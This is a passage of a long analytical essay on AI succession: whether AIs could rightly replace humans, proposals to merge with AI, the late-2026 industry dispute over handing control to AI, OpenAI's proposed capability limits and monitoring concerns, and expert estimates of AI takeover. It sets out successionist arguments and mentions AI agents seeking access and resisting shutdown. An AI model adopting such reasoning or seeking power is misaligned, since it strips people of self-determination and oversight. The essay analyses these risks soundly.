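The first premise is the easiest to accept. If hurting a person is wrong because of the pain, then causing the same pain in a machine would be wrong too. Many opponents of AI succession accept this. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for siding with humans against digital life.

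However, equal or greater worth does not entitle a being to take someone else's place. People don't accept that kind of replacement among themselves. A gifted and cheerful family has no claim on the house of a dull and gloomy one, and parents wouldn't swap their baby for one who would grow up happier.

Even philosophers who think the best future is the one with the largest total well-being, and who could dismiss these reactions as bias, have little reason to want humans gone. AIs would give up so little by leaving the Earth its sunlight that a future with both AIs and humans would contain almost as much machine well-being as one with AIs alone. On this reasoning, AIs might deserve most of the universe, but they would have little need to take the Earth from humans.

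### Whether anyone would be there

The second premise fails completely if the successors feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Its machines might prove theorems and compose symphonies, but nothing would matter to them.

Nobody knows how to rule this out. Some theories of consciousness imply that the right kind of information processing is enough, and others that only living bodies can have experiences. Asking the AI wouldn't help much, since a model that learned from human writing could describe joy and grief fluently whether or not it felt them. Even if the first successors were conscious, competition might later favour ones that weren't, as Bostrom argued in 2004. Faggella's test would therefore have to cover the successors' descendants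 too.

A successionist might accept the gamble. Let a human future be worth 1 and a future of conscious successors be worth m, and suppose that a future of unconscious machines is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the successors would be conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever

p × m > 1.

If m is 1,000, a 0.2% chance that the AI successors are conscious is enough to justify replacing everyone under this argument, even though the result would almost certainly be a universe in which nobody feels anything.

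The formula omits the option of waiting. By Ord's estimate of how fast distant galaxies recede, a thousand-year delay would shrink the reachable universe by about one part in 5 million. A larger loss would come from other dangers. If humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself by other means, waiting a century would forfeit about 10% of the expected value. But if successors built today had a 50% chance of being conscious, and a century of research could make this nearly certain, waiting would still raise the expected value from 0.5m to about 0.9m, which would give a successionist who cared about the successors' welfare good reason to slow down.

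In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would want AI successors to be conscious, to exist as individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. He would still have an objection, which he illustrates by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take over the Earth. He thinks that learning the aliens were conscious and loved art would make the prospect less bleak, but that people would still be right to defend themselves.

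### Consent and loyalty to one's own kind

Alexander's aliens plan to kill people, whereas Moravec's machines might wait for them to die out. But even a peaceful takeover can wrong people. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his *New York Times* analysis, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a big red button. If they press it, China moves so far ahead of every other country that they can barely understand what happens at the frontier of science or geopolitics, and they can never take back control. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, and may never have to work again.

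Many Americans would refuse, and they could do so simply because they wanted a say in what happened to them, without thinking that Chinese people were worth less. This answers much of the charge of selfishness, because people can object to rule by AIs for the same reason while fully accepting that the AIs matter.

Klein uses the example to question AI's hoped-for success as well as its dangers. He describes an exchange on *The Daily Show* with Jacob Coxon, a former AI researcher who had come to warn about extinction. Coxon interrupted a joke about the promised utopia to say that he believed in it. He expected a fully automated economy to eliminate all jobs and provide everyone with a high income. The host, Jon Stewart, was not persuaded.

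Building AI successors differs from having children in who gets to consent. Couples decide for themselves whether to have children, and other people's children don't take over their homes. But a few companies could build successors to all eight billion people, most of whom would have had no part in the decision. A vote would help, but if 90% of people agreed, 800 million would still lose their say in the future against their will. Successors who respected consent would have to leave those people somewhere to govern themselves.

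Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, openly defends human primacy as "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that humans built civilisation and so may keep running it, even if AIs join the conversation. The Harvard Salient found this a thin defence because Ball didn't explain what makes human life good. The appeal to history would also weaken if AIs built most of the world's cities and wrote most of its books over the next three centuries, since they could then make the same claim.

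Ball goes further in *These Parchment Barriers*, which is about states that no longer need their citizens. He argues that no amount of discovery or growth would be worth the loss of people's long-run autonomy. Someone with an incurable disease might disagree, but she could want AIs to find a cure without wanting them to govern her afterwards.

Loyalty to one's own kind has limits too. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter rather than a stranger's, but she may not make the stranger's daughter work for her own. If AIs were conscious, people could keep their homes and governments, but would have a much weaker claim to keep the AIs as servants. Sutton asks why anyone would want greater beings to be subservient. That is a good question, and it is also a reason not to build such beings until people know what they would owe to them.

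### From inevitable to good

The two halves of the third premise conflict. Succession isn't inevitable if people can stop it, and if they can't, blaming them for selfishly resisting it is pointless.

Sutton's four steps make succession look likely if research continues without restraint, but the first is weaker than it seems. The world has no single government, yet scientists who have cloned monkeys have so far apparently refrained from cloning people, partly because many countries forbid it. AI offers much more money and military power than cloning, so restraint would be harder and might only delay succession. Delay would still matter if it gave people time to make the successors conscious or kind.

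Believing that something is inevitable can also help to make it happen. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who observes that people who build AI often feel helpless and that some want an outside force to stop them. It also quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who says that betting on machine intelligence has been the best predictor of any organisation's success in recent decades. If roon is right, organisations have a strong incentive to hand more and more to machines. That incentive doesn't make the handover good, just as employers' strong incentives to hire children in the nineteenth century didn't make child labour good.

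### The charge of pro-extinctionism

The philosopher Émile Torres calls views of this kind "pro-extinctionist". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Many successionists would accept terminal extinction, though most would hate final extinction. In *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (2025), Torres argues that this attitude is widespread in Silicon Valley, and that a world built for posthumans would probably have no lasting place for ordinary people.

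The charge fits some of their writing better than the rest. Moravec did tell people to bow out, which supports Torres's reading, but in the same book he wanted to keep the Earth for biological humans. Sutton speaks of succession from humanity to AI, but he told Patel that the successors might also be augmented humans. Faggella's definition concerns who should control the future, so a worthy successor could satisfy it and keep every human alive.

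None of the three makes human survival a condition of success, though. Someone who values the flourishing of intelligence above all could regret people's deaths and still consider the outcome a success. Torres is right that this is a disagreement about goals, which better engineering could not resolve.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who also led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests why the view that AI could acceptably replace humans spreads. People who build AI are proud of their work but also hear that it might displace everyone they love, and holding both thoughts is painful. An ideology that presents replacement as heroic, or at least unavoidable, removes the discomfort, so people will tend to adopt it and pass it on whether or not it is true. The ideology can draw on existing ideas about machines as children or humans as a passing stage of evolution.

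This account of how ideas compete is plausible, but Kulveit has not measured how many people the mechanism affects. It also can't refute successionism, since a belief that people hold for comfort may still be true. The belief that humans are irreplaceable comforts people too. The account is more useful as advice to AI developers, who should be suspicious if they are convinced by an argument that excuses their work.

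### The merge

Many people who dislike both replacement and a permanent struggle for control hope that humans and AIs will merge. Altman argued for this in his December 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds affected how they felt, while people improved the software. It could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought merging was probably the best available way to avoid conflict between humans and AIs.

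The alternative, he said, was that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree. Critics have quoted the line ever since. A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, and it has no further role after that.

The proposal's weak point is speed. Suppose a merged person does 1% of a job with her brain, at the usual human pace, and her AI does the other 99% s times as fast. The pair's overall speed, compared with a person working alone, is

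1 / (0.01 + 0.99/s).

If s is 10,000, the pair works about 99 times as fast as a person. An AI that did the whole job would work 10,000 times as fast as a person, or about 100 times as fast as the pair. Making the AI faster would hardly help the pair, because the brain's part of the work already takes almost all the time.

Implants might not speed up the brain's part much either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people process information for deliberate action at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in vastly more. They predicted that Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink to widen the connection between brains and computers, would get little more from a brain implant than from a telephone. Implants could get around this limit by replacing some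 of the brain's thinking, but the more they replaced, the less of the merged person would be human.

### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess is one of the few fields with a record of people and machines working together while the machines improved. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw because the computer removed his advantage in calculation.

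For some years, teams of humans and computers played better chess than either did alone. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs won with three ordinary computers. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which program to consult and when to doubt it. Hydra, a powerful chess machine playing alone, had no chance against a strong player with a laptop.

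At another such tournament in 2014, according to the writer Kevin Kelly, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Those figures leave out draws and the number of games each side played, so the human contribution may have been small by then.

Programs have since become several hundred rating points stronger. In chess ratings, a player rated D points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points a game. The best programs are now very roughly 750 points above the best human, who could therefore expect to score a little over one point in a hundred games. A human partner improves on the program's play only if she overrules it and is right more often than wrong when she does. If the program were right in 60 of every 100 disagreements, a good judge could pick out some of the other 40. If it were right in 99, she would have to find the single exception, usually with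 no way to check it except by using the program.

By the early 2020s, people could probably no longer improve on the play of chess programs. In recent finals of the correspondence world championship, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly every game has ended in a draw. The evidence is imperfect because perfect play in chess may always lead to a draw, in which case even a person who improved on the program's moves could not win. Still, people seem to have remained helpful for about twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion.

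The human in a merged pair could stay useful longer in other work than in chess, which has fixed rules and an undisputed goal that programmers could build into the machine. In a business or a marriage, people often work out what they want as they go along, so an AI can't simply look it up. The human might therefore contribute purposes long after she stopped contributing skill. But an AI that served her purposes without consulting her would be faster, as Critch's automated firms are. Her role would survive competition only if laws or the AI's loyalty protected it, and an unmerged human would need the same protection.

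### Humans and AIs as one organism

One line of biological thought is more hopeful. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual. Such a merger has happened before. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria that a larger cell took in. The two came to depend on each other, and natural selection began to act on them as a unit. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that AIs that influence whom people meet, how they communicate and what they can obtain might start a similar process without anyone intending it.

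Selection can act on a pair as a unit only if the pair reproduces more or less together. Cells pass their mitochondria to their daughter cells, but parents don't pass a particular AI to their children, and people can easily switch assistants. For now, AIs spread through companies' decisions, while humans spread by having children. A human–AI individual would need something to link the reproduction of the two, such as an assistant that stayed with a family for generations and affected how many children the family had.

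Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks life has always become more complex through mergers, with simpler replicators combining to form more complex ones. In one experiment, his team filled a computer with short strings of random code, then repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result and split it again. After millions of these interactions, programs that could copy themselves appeared, although nobody had written one or rewarded copying. Agüera y Arcas argues that people are already in symbiosis with their technology, since most of us would soon die without it. He therefore regards talk of humans against AIs as misguided.

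Symbiosis can be bad for one partner. The bacteria that became mitochondria had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria retain only 37 and can no longer live outside a cell. They are extremely numerous, but the cell controls when they divide. Humans in a similar relationship with an AI civilisation would survive, perhaps in great numbers, but would be just as disempowered as the pets in the previous section. Past technology also needed people to build and run it, so our long history with tools is little evidence of how we would fare with tools that can be built and run without us.

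### The dispute over handing over control

By late 2026, AI companies were arguing over the question. According to EconoTimes, Altman told the *New York Times* on 18 November that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or advocate transferring control to AI, and that this could happen by accident or design. Ball uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that human primacy will end. In his essay of that name for OpenAI, he describes managers giving up control so they can keep up with competitors, much as they do in Critch's production web.

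Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He says the public overwhelmingly rejects this view, but cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. One observer's estimate can't show how common the view is in that community.

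*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that many of them think it should. The argument is that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Supporters compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers when the cars are safer. But a passenger still chooses where to go, and a regulator can take a faulty car off the road, so people could accept self-driving cars and still refuse to let AIs set humanity's goals.

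Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, compares rule by AI to autocracy. Autocracy's defenders have always promised better and faster decisions, and he thinks that promise would be no excuse even if it were true.

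Critics could cite some of Amodei's earlier remarks. Mills reports that Amodei said society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that AIs might one day lead research and give humans orders. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman said on 4 November that OpenAI opposed reducing people to tasks that AIs consider worthy of reward. Altman seems to have had Amodei's essay in mind. But Amodei had presented this economy as one possibility among others, and added that the AIs' judgments could ultimately come from human values. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

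Williams still thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi finds Amodei's denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and notes that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also rejects handoverism.

Amodei's defence distinguishes governing people from doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is sound for any single task, but it could weaken as AIs take on more tasks, for example if members of parliament came to rely on them to draft and explain every law. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. He wants limits on AIs that build their successors without meaningful human supervision, and he would slow some uses of AI to protect jobs.

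He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human agency while releasing ever more capable automation, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. The criticism has some merit, though it also applies to his own company's products.

Zvi complains that none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes using monitoring and well-aligned AIs to stay ahead of dangerous ones. Zvi points out that this requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one. Zvi thinks not building superintelligence is the only other plan that would avoid a handover without leading to something at least as bad.

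### Limits on intelligence relative to people

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the AI. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

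This differs from OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested limiting how much AI capability could grow each year and having an international authority inspect the largest projects. A yearly cap would slow AI down but eventually allow any level of intelligence, whereas a limit relative to people could keep AI from advancing past that limit for as long as society wanted.

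To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit the text that really follows. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N pieces that appeared, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity would be 4, the same as for a guess among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and over the past decade models with lower scores have generally been more capable in other ways too.

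Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text differently. If a model treats a word as one piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability. Laboratories could fix this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen.

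Pachocki also admits that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay below the limit and still release a far more capable product. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI computed its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

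Perplexity is an especially awkward basis for a limit set relative to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than humans did, though AI was still far behind people at most jobs at the time. Regulators would have to use other evidence to decide what score corresponds to an AI somewhat smarter than a person.

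Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Monitoring may be the hardest detail. Brockman warned that researchers now rely partly on reading models' written reasoning, and that more advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

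A limit on how smart each AI may be would also do little to limit how many AIs run or how fast they work. A million copies of an AI only as clever as a good engineer could outproduce most companies, and the arguments about outcompetition and wages apply even to AIs at that level. To keep people in control, governments would need to restrict how many such systems run and what authority they hold.

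Altman and Brockman also do not explain which human abilities would raise the limits. If an engineer who works with an AI assistant counts as a more capable human, every better assistant would justify a smarter AI, and the limits would rise with the technology they were supposed to restrain.

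## How likely experts judge these outcomes

Whether limits on AI are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how likely AI is to displace people without them. Published estimates of AI risk are of limited help here, because most forecasters give either the chance of human extinction or one combined figure for extinction and disempowerment. Extinction estimates leave out a future in which everyone lives comfortably on a reserve, and combined figures may include that future but don't separate it from mass death.

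Lists of experts' estimates add to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define doom differently. It gives Paul Christiano's estimate as 46%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50% for human extinction. But when Christiano set out his views in detail in 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover that killed most people at 11%.

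Reports of these estimates can also confuse time horizons. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at over 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but a summary above the article gives the period as "this decade". A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to about 4% by the end of 2030.

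### Christiano's estimates

Unusually, Christiano estimated the outcomes separately in 2023. His figures cover roughly the first ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AIs take over and most people survive | 11% |
| AIs take over and most people die | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
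| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

He gave takeover as a whole a 22% chance, and the first row is that figure minus the takeovers that kill most people. The last row includes permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy. By these figures, humanity was somewhat more likely to lose its future with most people still alive (26%) than to suffer mass death (20%).

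Even this breakdown leaves out some kinds of displacement. Christiano counted AI rule as a takeover only if people had failed to build AIs that shared their values or cared a lot about helping them, so the benevolent rulers that Teslo's acquaintance hoped for would not count. Christiano also warned that his numbers were rough guesses, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

His recent statements are more alarming. In September 2026, after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He added that losing control of a superintelligence could result in most people dying, so he still treats loss of control and mass death as separate events. In November he said that the chance of a takeover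 would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, Christiano and Wiblin report.

Christiano's coin flip and his 22% rest on different assumptions, so the gap between them does not mean his estimate rose by that much. In 2023 he had already put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, while his 22% allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. His timing has changed more clearly. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, though he gave no number for this.

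### When AI would displace humans

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about displacement directly in a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The participants spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

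Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. These are the two groups' median answers at the end of the project.

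| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms humans at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that within 1,000 years AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |
| When AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

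Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of more than 160. Their estimates are almost the same when they cover a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The sceptics thought the dangers would arrive much later, partly because they expected some tasks to still need humans, and partly because they thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence to do severe harm.

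The last two rows also suggest that the sceptics did not see displacement as unlikely. Taken at face value, their median date means they expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world within about four centuries. Yet they gave the listed harms only a 30% chance of happening within a thousand years, so many of them must have thought AI could take over humanity's role without leaving people miserable or few in number. If a large population of humans lived like contented pets, they would report high well-being, and the question would not count this as a bad outcome.

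The concerned group's 20% does not represent expert opinion in general, because the organisers chose its members for their worry about AI. In the institute's earlier and larger tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

Eight weeks of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The sceptics had started at 0.10% and the concerned group at 25%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

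The sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. They gave their forecasts before the self-replication tests and the Hugging Face intrusion described earlier, so their figures may no longer reflect their views.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people, but each person gives much less thought to the answers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2022 it added a question about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

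AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the 2023 edition.

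A quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. The spread may also reflect different readings of the question. A researcher who expected people to live well under AI rule would have to decide whether that was as severe as extinction, and the survey does not record that decision.

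Small changes in wording can affect experts' estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% both with and without the phrase "within the next 100 years", but 10% when the question asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so the narrower question should not have produced a higher answer.

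Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that questions framed this way promote the idea they are meant to test. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent also answered a separate question about extremely bad outcomes, and that all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but merely mentioning extinction could still make people take it more seriously, because all four questions mention it.

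Wording had a much larger effect on the dates. In the 2024 edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, even though the two questions describe nearly the same event. The 56-year gap is about three times the change in the first date since 2016, when it was 2061. The arguments about wages and institutional leverage depend on when full automation happens.

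Selection could also distort the results. In the Harvard study, people attending a public event on AI risk answered a version of the question before the event began. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. AI Impacts didn't recruit from such an audience, but nine in ten of the researchers it contacted did not reply. In its sample, 51% gave the catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be about 34%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

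The survey's questions about the next thirty years bear more directly on displacement. Around 70% of researchers thought growing inequality and authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% felt the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Many researchers therefore worry about people losing economic and political power even if they doubt that AIs will seize it. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though researchers could think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else.

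### Dominance, delay and law

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In their view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals that competed for status and survival. AIs did not evolve this way, so they would have it only if someone built it in.

That same year, Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a robot needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. More generally, an AI may seek money, access or freedom from supervision because these help with almost any task. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports Russell, because the agents sought access as a means to another goal. But seeking access to one company is much narrower than seeking power in general.

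LeCun's argument also casts doubt only on the idea that AIs will attack or confine people. It has no bearing on whether people lose wages or institutional leverage, because the ambitions of people and firms would drive those losses.

The second reason for low estimates is that society changes slowly. The labour data described earlier fit this view. Portfolio reports that experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, which is very different from replacing the people who do that work.

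Slow adoption would mainly give people more time to respond, and it could still end in displacement, as the sceptics' date of 2450 implies. People who expect slow social change do not always expect slow technical progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster in spring 2026 expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Christiano fears that automated AI research could then bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the past decade has. If so, we could learn little about how much time was left from how slowly employers adopt AI.

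Finally, people can pass laws, and the Los Angeles Times describes policymakers in Washington and Sacramento hurrying to impose new limits on AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% preferred a slower pace, and just as many preferred a faster one. The samples and questions differ, so the rise in support for slowing AI may be smaller than it looks.

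In 2023, Christiano put the chance that human-built AIs would take over at 15%, compared with about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, which suggests that a response could matter a great deal. He now doubts that slowing down would be easy, because AI companies' security is weak and someone might steal a very powerful system that a company had built but held back. His estimates are also a reason not to use low forecasts to argue that regulation is unnecessary. As a reader of Hanania's essay pointed out, some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to step in.

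### How much the numbers can tell us

Forecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. There is no record of earlier superintelligences, so their estimates depend heavily on what they choose as a comparison. In the adversarial study, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates even before forecasters consider any facts about AI.

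Events will not settle the disagreement quickly either. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly between 2023 and 2100, they would expect a 98% chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe. The sceptics would expect nearly 100%, so reaching 2030 safely would be almost no evidence for either side. Most of the study's shorter-term questions will have answers by then, but forecasters who do well on those may not be good at predicting outcomes for the rest of the century.

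Some published numbers are not probabilities of events. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one such result after criticism, according to *Introducing LEAP*, a post about its expert panel. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched AI's progress. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as though it were the chance of rapid progress. But if every expert gave that scenario a 23% chance, they might well predict that almost none of the panel would choose it.

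Estimates from inside AI companies have their own bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees, in which Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. The organisers admit that they recruited through their own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety staff are overrepresented. A sample this small and self-selected cannot show what insiders in general believe, though insiders may know things that outsiders don't.

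Many forecasters try to be more careful by breaking the question into steps. In his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. This method makes clear where people disagree, but it can also give an impression of precision, as in *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. After a year of new evidence, its author had become less confident that intelligence makes AIs moral and more confident that people could spot and stop a dangerous one.

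A chain of premises gives the probability of one route, and people could lose their place by several. Suppose a route requires four things to happen, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all four happen is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If there were four such routes, independent of one another, the chance that at least one led to displacement would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ = 43%.

A forecaster who studied only one of them and reported 13% would be far too optimistic.

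Real routes are not fully independent. If all four depended on the same first premise, such as AI becoming capable enough, the total risk would be about 37%. The more premises they shared, the closer it would be to 13%. Independent safeguards can lower the risk. If three safeguards each had a 50% chance of blocking a route, all three would fail one time in eight.
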